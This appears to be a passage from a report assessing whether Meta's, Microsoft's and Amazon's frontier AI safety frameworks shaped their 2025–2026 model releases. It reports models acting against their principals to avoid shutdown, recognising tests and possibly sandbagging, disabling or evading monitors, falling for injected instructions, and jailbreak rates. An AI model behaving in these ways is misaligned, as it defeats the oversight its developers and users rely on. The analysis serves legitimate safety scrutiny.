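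Money probably mattered too. Meta told investors on the call that it would spend between $66 billion and $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and significantly more in 2026. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta, because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. That argument is weaker if a model costs far more to build and competitors can copy it. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) suggested that the new goal could lead Meta to play down open source. A commentary carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and interpreted the sentence about being careful as a statement about both business and safety.

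On the call, Zuckerberg tied the safety concerns to approaching "real superintelligence", but he said Meta was already getting models that were too big for others to use and might mainly help competitors. Meta would therefore have had commercial reasons to keep its next model closed, whatever the safety tests found.

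## Meta's Muse Spark, first kept closed and then released as open weights

A year after Llama 4, Meta stopped giving away its best language model. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model, available only through its assistant, Meta AI. On 15 October it published the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open.

Both decisions are evidence of whether Meta's framework constrains its releases. Meta broke with its practice for Llama when it withheld Muse Spark's weights in April, and it had rated the model as high risk without safeguards. Publishing the weights in October meant giving up some of those safeguards, so the framework should have made that release difficult to approve.

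| Date in 2026 | Model | Form of release | What Meta disclosed about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | High chemical and biological risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, but open to outside developers through an API | High risk not ruled out in two areas before safeguards |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights | A model card |
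| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Strongest reasoning mode held back for more safety tests |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | High chemical and biological risk not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights | A model card and a statement that the model met the framework's thresholds |

### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta replaced its 2025 framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. Version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April and comes with a change log listing the main differences.

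The biggest difference is in how much a model has to help an attacker before Meta must act. In 2025 the highest risk level was for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being "a material factor". A model can be a material factor even when the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, so more models should reach the thresholds.

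Meta also changed the baseline it compares a model with, at least for cyberattacks. All three cyber scenarios now depend on whether AI makes the attack much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Under that baseline, Osprey, the invented model that helped scammers far more than the internet alone did but barely more than existing AI models did, would probably count as high risk. But Meta's glossary keeps the old definition of an uplift study, which includes existing AI models in the comparison, and Meta doesn't explain which baseline applies when the two conflict.

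The new framework includes some numerical thresholds. If a model solves 75% or more of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta has to run harder and more realistic tests. Until it finishes them, it rates the model as high risk and does not deploy it. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop such a weapon. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when people use typical jailbreaks.

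In 2025, the audit by Stelling and colleagues found no company that published a limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. Meta's example is such a limit, but a loose one, since it would let attackers get an unsafe answer up to 60% of the time. Meta says it may set a stricter limit for more capable models or riskier releases.

#### Loss of control

Version 2 adds a third area of risk, loss of control. Meta defines this as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Zuckerberg had written the previous summer that Meta was seeing "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", The Decoder reported.

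Meta looks for two failures that could lead to disaster, rather than trying to list every disaster that could follow. In the first, the company can no longer judge a model's safety before release, because AI has sped up development so much that people can't test the results in time, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the second, the company can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables its monitors or learns to avoid them.

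Meta examines a model more fully if it passes any of several checkpoints, such as reliably completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta says threat modelling in this area is at an early stage and expects its approach to change.

#### Who approves a launch

The 2025 framework left the final assessment to senior managers. Version 2 names two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign the model's risk level before safeguards. The Director manages the assessment and the reports, and the Chief AI Officer approves the launch.

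Naming the positions makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the Director and also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models. An internal governance team reviews the process periodically and the board oversees compliance, but neither has to approve individual launches. Meta also promised to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation.

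#### When Meta has to publish

Meta promised a preparedness report, its term for a detailed safety report, for every frontier release, open or closed. Each report must give the model's risk level, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for deploying it. The deadline is vague. Meta says it will publish the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but later refers to the report as "published alongside" the release.

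Meta also promised to update a report promptly if circumstances change its risk assessment. One of its two examples is a model moving from a closed deployment to an open release, as Muse Spark did six months later.

#### The duty to stop

In 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical level. In the change log, it says it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". It also replaced "Do not release", the instruction for high-risk models, with "Deploy with mitigations".

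The change for high-risk models is mostly in wording, because the 2025 framework also let Meta release such a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The change for critical-risk models matters more. Meta previously had to halt before looking for a way to lower the risk, but it can now continue if its safeguards are already good enough.

Meta's framework gives two different standards for how well safeguards must work. The table of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which would let Meta continue with any risk it was willing to accept. The explanation below the table is stricter. It requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is close to the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks nobody can reduce.

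Meta at least disclosed in its change log that it had removed the duty to stop. Zhu found that companies were less open about most of the changes they made to their frameworks.

### What the April tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages and is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Google took 22 days to publish its first, much thinner model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said on launch day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), that it was sharing the report, so the 28 April text may have replaced an earlier version. If there was no earlier version, Meta was arguably "timely" but did not publish the report alongside the release.

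Before adding safeguards, Meta tested whether Muse Spark had scientific knowledge useful for weapons, could fix failed laboratory procedures, and could help with the steps that usually stop an attacker. The model did well enough that Meta could not rule out that it would materially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so Meta rated it high risk.

In response, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect and deter people who persistently misuse it, and to monitor possible attackers over long periods. With these safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. It had rated cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower even without them. Muse Spark solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on its first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, Muse Spark solved none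 of the ten more realistic scenarios.

Meta compared the model with its main competitors, and some of the results were not flattering:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests, BioTIER (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Refusal of requests about chemical agents (higher is safer) | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
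| Success of attacks seeking help with cyber misuse (lower is safer) | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Success of persistent jailbreaks against general content rules (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Compliance with harmful multi-step tasks, AgentHarm (lower is safer) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Agentic misalignment (lower is safer) | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

Muse Spark was very good at refusing the requests that led to its high rating. It scored 98% on BioTIER, well above the 80% in Meta's framework. It did worse against an attacker who adapted over several messages, although that test covered breaches of Meta's content rules in general, not just those involving weapons.

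The last row comes from a test of whether a model acts against the people it works for, perhaps to avoid being shut down. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score, and Muse Spark got 47.7%. Two of its three competitors scored zero. Meta published the 50% limit on the day it launched the model, so it probably knew Muse Spark's score when it chose the limit. The limit applies only to models that have reached certain abilities, and Meta may have concluded that Muse Spark hadn't, but the limit still doesn't seem demanding.

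#### A model that noticed it was being tested

Meta also had Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception in AI, test the model. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had observed. If a model behaves better in tests than it would with ordinary users, the test results overstate its safety.

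Meta followed this up and found signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. It says that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch, and that they were mainly external tests whose materials were already public. Muse Spark may therefore have seen some of the questions during training. In Meta's own tests for dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

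This is fairly good evidence, but it depends largely on what the model writes down. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. The problem affects the chemical and biological rating less than the others, because a model that hides its abilities would look safer than it is, and Meta had already rated Muse Spark as high risk in that area. The moderate ratings for cyber and loss of control depend more on the model having shown its full abilities.

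### Why Meta kept the weights in April

The April report supports a good safety argument for a closed release, though Meta doesn't make that argument there. Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards, and Meta has to run the model itself to use two of the three kinds of safeguard it listed: detecting persistent misuse and monitoring suspected attackers. Meta's framework also requires it to test an open release against people who can retrain the model, whereas for a closed release it considers only attackers who reach the model through an interface. Meta cleared Muse Spark specifically for release in Meta AI, and it would have needed more evidence to clear the release of the weights.

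Meta published version 2 of its framework only on launch day, but well before then, the 2025 framework already barred it from releasing a high-risk model without adequate safeguards.

Wang gave safety as a reason only later, and only in general terms. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang said in October that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson was paraphrasing a Bloomberg report, so Wang's own wording may have been more specific. As reported, his statement describes a policy for all of Meta's best models, not a finding that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release.

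The motive for such a policy could just as easily be commercial. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help Meta's competitors. Muse Spark was the first product of a new and expensive laboratory, and Meta described it as "a ground-up overhaul" of its AI work, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Llama models it replaced had a middling reception, so Meta had an obvious reason to keep its first good model in a long time to itself.

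Zuckerberg also said at the April launch that the Muse family would include new open-source models. So Meta may already have planned to keep each new flagship closed and open other models later.

The April launch therefore counts as changed in form compared with Llama. The framework could well have contributed, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company would have released the weights if the biology tests had raised no concerns. The evidence that the framework affected the safeguards is better, because Meta says in the report that it added them in response to the high-risk rating. But some doubt remains, since a company launching a chatbot to a mass audience would have trained it to refuse questions about nerve agents anyway.

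### The closed releases that followed

One of Meta's extensions of Muse Spark, called Muse Spark Contemplating, has several AI agents work on a question together. Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that this did not change the model's risk ratings.

Muse Spark 1.1, in July, was a bigger step because outside developers could build the model into their own software and connect it to tools. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company could not rule out high risk in two areas before safeguards were applied, compared with one area in April.

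The tools also made some April results more relevant. Muse Spark had complied with 26% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, and hidden instructions in the material it was reading could often mislead it. Meta had called those results a baseline because most of the attacks assumed that users could connect the model to outside tools, which Meta AI did not allow at the time. Three months later Meta was selling access to version 1.1, which users could connect to outside tools, so it could no longer treat the attacks as hypothetical, although the new version may have been harder to misuse than its predecessor.

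Muse Spark 1.3 is the clearest case of safety testing holding back part of a Meta launch. On 2 September, Meta released the model's existing reasoning modes and said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that maximum reasoning would come "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable, so testing that mode separately makes sense. Holding it back probably put Meta at a disadvantage, since Meta compared 1.3 in the launch post with OpenAI and Anthropic models at their maximum settings.

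Meta gave the reason publicly at the time, which is better evidence than most delays offer. But it mentioned only safety testing in general, without naming the framework, a threshold or a worrying result. It also hadn't announced an earlier date for the mode. Perhaps the tests took longer than the rest of the launch and Meta didn't want to wait for them. That would still be a small success for the framework, which allows Meta to deploy a frontier model only after assessing its residual risk. But it doesn't show that Meta would have withheld the mode if the tests had gone badly.

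Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) called the two Wonder models the company's most capable to date. Meta's risk findings resembled April's. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta published a model card and promised a full report "soon".

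### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta began its return to open weights in August by releasing Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Glimmer's model card also appears on the page for *Optime 30B*, a model posted by an outside developer, arpecious. Open weights can spread like this within weeks, under names Meta doesn't control.

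In early September Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Six weeks later it opened the previous version instead. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The announcement doesn't give a version number, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched in August.

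So the weights that people can download come from a later model than the one in the April report, and Meta trained this later model further "to make it more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed 1.3. A base model is the model before a company trains it to behave in particular ways, and it already contains most of the knowledge. Meta therefore did not release an obsolete design, although 1.3 and Wonder had both overtaken Muse Spark Open.

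### Which safeguards survive a download

If someone with some training in biology asks Meta AI for help growing a pathogen, the model will probably refuse. If they find a working jailbreak, a filter may still block the answer. If they keep trying for several weeks, Meta may notice the pattern through its monitoring and can close their account.

If he downloads Muse Spark Open, only the refusals are left. He can run the model without a filter, nobody sees his questions, and he has no account to lose. He doesn't need a data centre, because Meta says the whole model fits on two of Apple's high-end desktop computers. (Many people will use Muse Spark Open through companies that host it, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. Those companies can filter and monitor requests if they choose to, but a determined attacker can avoid them.)

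The April figures are therefore a poor guide to the open model. Meta measured the 98% refusal rate for dangerous biology requests on the whole deployed system, not on the model alone. But in the cyber-misuse test, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so nearly all the protection came from the model's own training. If the same is true for biology, the open model would refuse almost as reliably even before Meta's extra safety training. That training is a sensible response to the missing filters and may have closed the gap.

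A harder problem is that a person who downloads the model can change it. Its refusals come from training, and further training can remove them. Developers also have legitimate reasons to retrain open models, and on release day Meta's engineers added Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, their software for doing so. Retraining a model this large takes far more computing power than running it, which rules out most amateurs. But if one well-equipped group removes the refusals and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

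Before the April launch, an outside team of human testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI. Meta can keep making such fixes to a closed model for as long as it runs the service, but anyone who has already downloaded Muse Spark Open can ignore them. Deleting Meta's own copy would not withdraw the open model either, because people can already run Unsloth's repackaged version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, themselves.

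### Did Muse Spark Open pass Meta's own test?

Meta wrote in the announcement that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This is the framework's third name in under two years. The October text governs this release, and Meta may have changed more than the title, so any comparison with April's rules is provisional.

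Those rules required Meta to consider attackers who could retrain the model, not just check how often it refuses requests. Meta also had to train the model on dangerous subjects itself, to find out how capable somebody else could make it. If the model was high risk without safeguards, Meta needed strong evidence that the safeguards would reduce the risk to moderate in the form it was releasing.

Muse Spark Open was probably high risk without safeguards. Meta had rated the original Muse Spark that way in April and couldn't rule out high risk for version 1.1 in July or for Wonder in October. Version 1.2 came between those two, and it would be surprising if it alone had fallen well below the threshold.

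Meta's engineers claimed only that the model was more robust without the filters around it, not that its refusals would withstand retraining. Meta might still have met its rule by making the refusals hard to remove, which would be an important result for every other company that wants to publish weights.

Another possibility is that Meta thought the model would add little to what people could already download. There is some support for this in the April report, where Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the obstacles that attackers have to overcome. One of the three scored 56% on the biological obstacles, against 50% for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92% on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on the chemical obstacles, 67% to 53%. If a model that helpful to attackers is already public, releasing another adds less harm, at least for biology.

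As with Meta's 2025 thresholds, this argument gets easier to make with every open release. It also fits badly with version 2, in which Meta moved away from asking whether a model uniquely enables an attack. The figures are for the April model, while version 1.2 had four more months of development.

Meta released the weights before publishing the full evaluation report, in which it would have to show which explanation is right. It put detailed results in the model card and said the report would be available "soon". Meta had done much the same with Wonder three days earlier, but it can still change or withdraw Wonder if outside experts find a serious error in that model's report.

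Muse Spark Open belongs under "documented only". The one visible change Meta made for the open release was additional safety training, which it says it did because open weights raise their own considerations. There is no reason to doubt that explanation. The framework did not prevent the release, and nothing suggests that it caused a delay.

### Why Meta opened a model again

Meta presents open weights as a matter of principle, saying they help bring the benefits of AI to everyone and advance safety research across the field. Its essay *The Future is for Everyone* argues for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. But that argument doesn't require open weights, since much of what Meta promises there is a personal agent for everyone, which a company can provide with a closed model. Meta also hasn't applied the principle to Wonder. Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's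 recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

Wang gave a more strategic reason. He expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants the centre of its development to stay in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, which he welcomes. Meta's claim that this is the most capable open-weight model from the United States fits this strategy. Meta had to offer developers a good model if it wanted them to build on its technology, and it faced competition from Chinese laboratories and the French company Mistral, which had just released an open model with a trillion parameters.

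European law is a less convincing explanation. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, and Kitson's article presents the release as taking advantage of that exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and Constantin pointed out that frontier models start out in that category. It is also meant for truly open-source models, and Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence with some commercial restrictions. The exemption would suit Glimmer much better, since that model is small and has a standard open licence.

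The timing suggests that commercial considerations mattered a good deal. Meta released the weights of version 1.2 six weeks after replacing it with 1.3 and three days after launching Wonder. By then, a competitor who copied the open model would get only Meta's third-best, and Meta could attract developers without giving away the products it was selling.

A cautious company might choose the same sequence. Running a model as a closed service for a couple of months lets the company see how people try to misuse it and use those lessons to train the open version. Caution and commercial interest would lead to different decisions only if Meta had an outdated model that it could give away without hurting its business but that failed the tests for open release. Meta has not reported ever having such a model.

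## Microsoft's and Amazon's launches under their frameworks

Microsoft and Amazon build their own AI models and also sell cloud access to other companies' models, which are often stronger. Each company published a safety framework in February 2025, mainly for the models it builds itself. Neither is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because of its framework.

Before Microsoft had a framework, a test went ahead there despite a requirement to get approval, and a launch slipped by ten months even though no AI safety commitment was involved.

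### The GPT-4 test in India and the delay of Recall

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

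The test didn't break a public AI safety commitment, because Microsoft hadn't made one yet. Microsoft signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and described the board that October in a policy paper, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* summarises. But the board was a real check on releases, and Microsoft bypassed it, so any later approval couldn't protect the people in the test.

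Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable with AI. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it on new laptops on 18 June. Security researchers who examined an early version found that it kept the text from those screenshots in a database that malware could easily copy. On 7 June Microsoft switched the feature off by default and promised stronger encryption and sign-in checks. On 13 June it removed Recall from the launch. It released the feature to testers in November and to the general public in April 2025.

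Recall's delay is unusually clear by the standards used for the other cases. Microsoft missed a public date, cited security at the time, and brought the feature back with safeguards that weren't in the original plan. But the written promise behind the delay concerned computer security. Earlier that May, after hackers had broken into Microsoft's own systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments the day after it announced Recall, but those cover severe risks from frontier models, not poorly protected screenshots.

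Outsiders could examine Recall before it shipped and show publicly what was wrong with it, but nobody outside the two companies could do that with the model in India. That difference in access probably explains much of why the two episodes went differently.

### Microsoft's release rule

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) describes up to two rounds of tests for a model. The first screens the model with benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows what Microsoft calls frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply for three dangerous abilities: helping with weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks, and working autonomously. Microsoft then rates the model on each ability before taking any safeguards into account.

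| Rating | Example for weapons | Example for autonomy | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only information that is already public | Does software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Allowed |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known weapon | Does tasks of a few hours, with a person correcting complex errors | Allowed |
| High | Gives someone with a science education meaningful help with a known weapon | Does several days' worth of general work, or nearly all coding at an expert's level | Only after further review and safeguards |
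| Critical | Makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to build and use | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | Only after further review and safeguards |

After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again, and the risk rating has to come down to medium or low. If it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, Microsoft says "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. That is firmer than many frameworks, under which a company only "may consider" a pause. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision, and they must also be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification, taking care not to reveal dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

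The weak point is the step between the two rounds. Under the 2025 text, a model has frontier capabilities only if it is significantly better than the best existing models in one general ability, or better than them in most. A Microsoft model that only equalled the best model on the market could therefore skip the weapons assessment. This makes some sense if the best model is harmless, but if that model is dangerous without its safeguards, Microsoft could release an equally dangerous one without rating it.

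Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, no longer defines frontier capabilities, though a model still needs them to qualify for the deeper assessment. Under the old version, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", plus any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 operations. Now it screens models that fall under the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act and its counterparts in California and New York. This is an improvement because regulators can now dispute the scope, but a model too small for those laws may avoid the screen.

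The revision added two dangerous abilities to the framework, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither has a threshold yet. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

### The models Microsoft hosts for others

Microsoft offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many other developers on its Foundry platform, and uses some of them in its own products. The release rule mostly doesn't apply to these models, because Microsoft describes the framework in the 2026 text as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning the development of its own models.

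The exception is for a model that Microsoft retrains using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, retraining would have to take more than 10^25 for the exception to apply. When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^24. Adapting a model for a product normally takes far less than either amount.

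Hosted models still go through Microsoft's general AI governance. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central pre-release process for checking that teams have dealt with the risks. There is also a reasonable case for leaving severe risks to the original developer, which knows the model best and usually has its own framework. A second full set of tests for weapons risks would be expensive and might find nothing new.

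Microsoft promised in Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks nobody can keep below the threshold, and hosting a model for thousands of businesses looks a lot like deploying it. If OpenAI misjudged one of its models, a separate review at Microsoft could catch the mistake. Microsoft's framework is supposed to govern its riskiest launches, but it doesn't require such a review, so it largely doesn't cover the strongest models Microsoft sells.

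### The MAI launches

Microsoft began releasing its own MAI models in August 2025, six months after it published the framework. It started with a language model, MAI-1-preview, and a voice model, then released an image generator in October. Microsoft also named a vision model, MAI-Vision-1, that month but had published no separate model card for it by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a risk rating for any of the four. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing human-level AI on its own, so it had a commercial reason to stay well behind the frontier.

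The first serious test of the framework was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft introduced in June 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the safety work in detail. Over 15 rounds, red-teamers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns of conversation. Microsoft used their findings to retrain the model, and by the end attacks in the highest-priority categories succeeded about 22% less often. A separate Microsoft team and outside contractors found that the model gave harmful answers in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages to requests it reliably refused in English. Microsoft added training data in those languages, which closed much of the gap.

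On Microsoft's own set of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, the model did about as well as its rivals:

| Type of jailbreak (share that succeeded) | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several tricks combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Adapted to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

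These tests measure how readily the model gives a harmful answer, not how much the answer would help an attacker. In the section on independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI wrote that structured tests for dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". Microsoft would need those tests to rate a model under the framework.

MAI-Thinking-1 may have been too small for the framework to apply. It uses 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. Reinforcement learning would have to add more than 40% to the model's total to reach even the EU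 threshold.

If that is why Microsoft skipped the tests, it followed the 2026 text. The result is still odd, because the framework lists advanced software engineering among the early signs of danger, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) promoted MAI-Thinking-1 as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on a difficult programming benchmark. The case for requiring at least the first round of tests would have been stronger under the 2025 text, which covered models that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities.

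Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating and refers readers to the technical report for safety. Although Microsoft is the provider, several headings, including the acceptable use policy, are followed only by the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information".

#### A safety gate that moves

The technical report does describe a rule that can hold back a version of a model. Every internal release candidate has to pass a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted release. A candidate that falls short on any one measure, say self-harm, can't go forward even if its average is good.

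Microsoft sets the pass mark by comparing the versions it trained in that cycle. It looks for the point where making a model safer starts to cause too many needless refusals or reduce quality too much, and places the mark at a fixed percentile along that trade-off curve. Microsoft AI argues that this keeps the standard current, since a fixed number would become too easy to meet as training methods improve.

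That works well for choosing between versions, but much less well for deciding whether to release any of them. If every version in a cycle gave dangerous help with pathogens, some would still rank near the top. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to set a limit based on how much harm people would find intolerable, and a pass mark based on what is achievable doesn't set that limit. The rule against getting worse helps only if the previous release was safe enough.

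#### The cyber models

Microsoft first offered MAI-Thinking-1 only to selected customers, then opened a public preview on 12 August. Neither the model card nor the launch post connects the wait to a safety test, and private previews are common for business software.

Safety concerns more plausibly shaped the launch of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which finds and repairs software flaws. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* explains that skills useful to defenders are dangerous in the hands of criminals. Microsoft therefore trained the model for defensive work and restricted it to customers of its MDASH security product whom it reviews and approves. Microsoft's red team tested the model and a third party assessed it independently, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*.

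The restriction fits the framework, which lists release to trusted users as a possible safeguard. But Microsoft built the model for a security product and isn't known to have planned a wider release, much as with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber the same month. The model descends from MAI-Thinking-1, according to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026). Microsoft therefore built a specialist hacking tool on a model it had released without structured tests of dangerous capabilities.

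By November it was much harder to dismiss MAI models as too weak to matter. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reported that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task, and that MAI Code 2 reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Microsoft's framework gives a high autonomy rating to a model that can do the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. Benchmark scores alone don't show that a model can do this, but they are a good reason to run the deeper assessment and publish the rating.

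No MAI model is publicly known to have reached a high or critical rating, but so few ratings have been published that this is weak evidence that none did. Microsoft documented a good deal of safety work for MAI-Thinking-1 but did not document applying the framework's release rule, so the outcome for that model is "no visible effect."

### Suleyman's containment promise

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has made a broader promise. In November 2025 he set out a goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape that control. In its launch post for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft likewise says that its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control".

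Taken literally, this promise is stricter than the framework because it applies to building a system, so it could end a project long before launch. But the promise includes no test for when a system is uncontainable, and the closest part of the framework, on loss of control, has no threshold. Somebody at Microsoft would have to make that decision, and outsiders cannot know what evidence would persuade them. Microsoft has since worked on more detailed rules for its models' behaviour, and in September 2026 it opened a consultation on a code of conduct, *Humanist AI in practice*.

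In November 2026 Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) contrasted this warning with Microsoft's race to build frontier AI and its decision to put AI agents on Windows 11 computers. The contrast is a bit unfair, because an agent that organises files doesn't design its successor. Strong coding models such as MAI Code 2 are closer to what worries Suleyman, since AI research consists largely of writing and testing code.

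Still, no public evidence suggests that Microsoft has built a model it couldn't contain, so there doesn't seem to have been a launch that the promise could have stopped. The promise will really be tested if Microsoft has a commercially valuable model that its own researchers aren't sure they can control.

### Amazon's release rule and the Nova evaluations

Amazon's rule is simpler. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to deploy frontier models "developed by Amazon" that "exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards in place". Like Microsoft's rule, this leaves out models the company hosts for others, including Anthropic's Claude.

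There are three thresholds. A model crosses the first, for weapons, if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public tools and research and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second covers cyberattacks, and the third covers AI that can automate AI research in ways that lead to severe risks, such as better weapons or hacking methods.

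Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, at the end of April 2025, and published an evaluation of it under the framework that July. It used three kinds of test:

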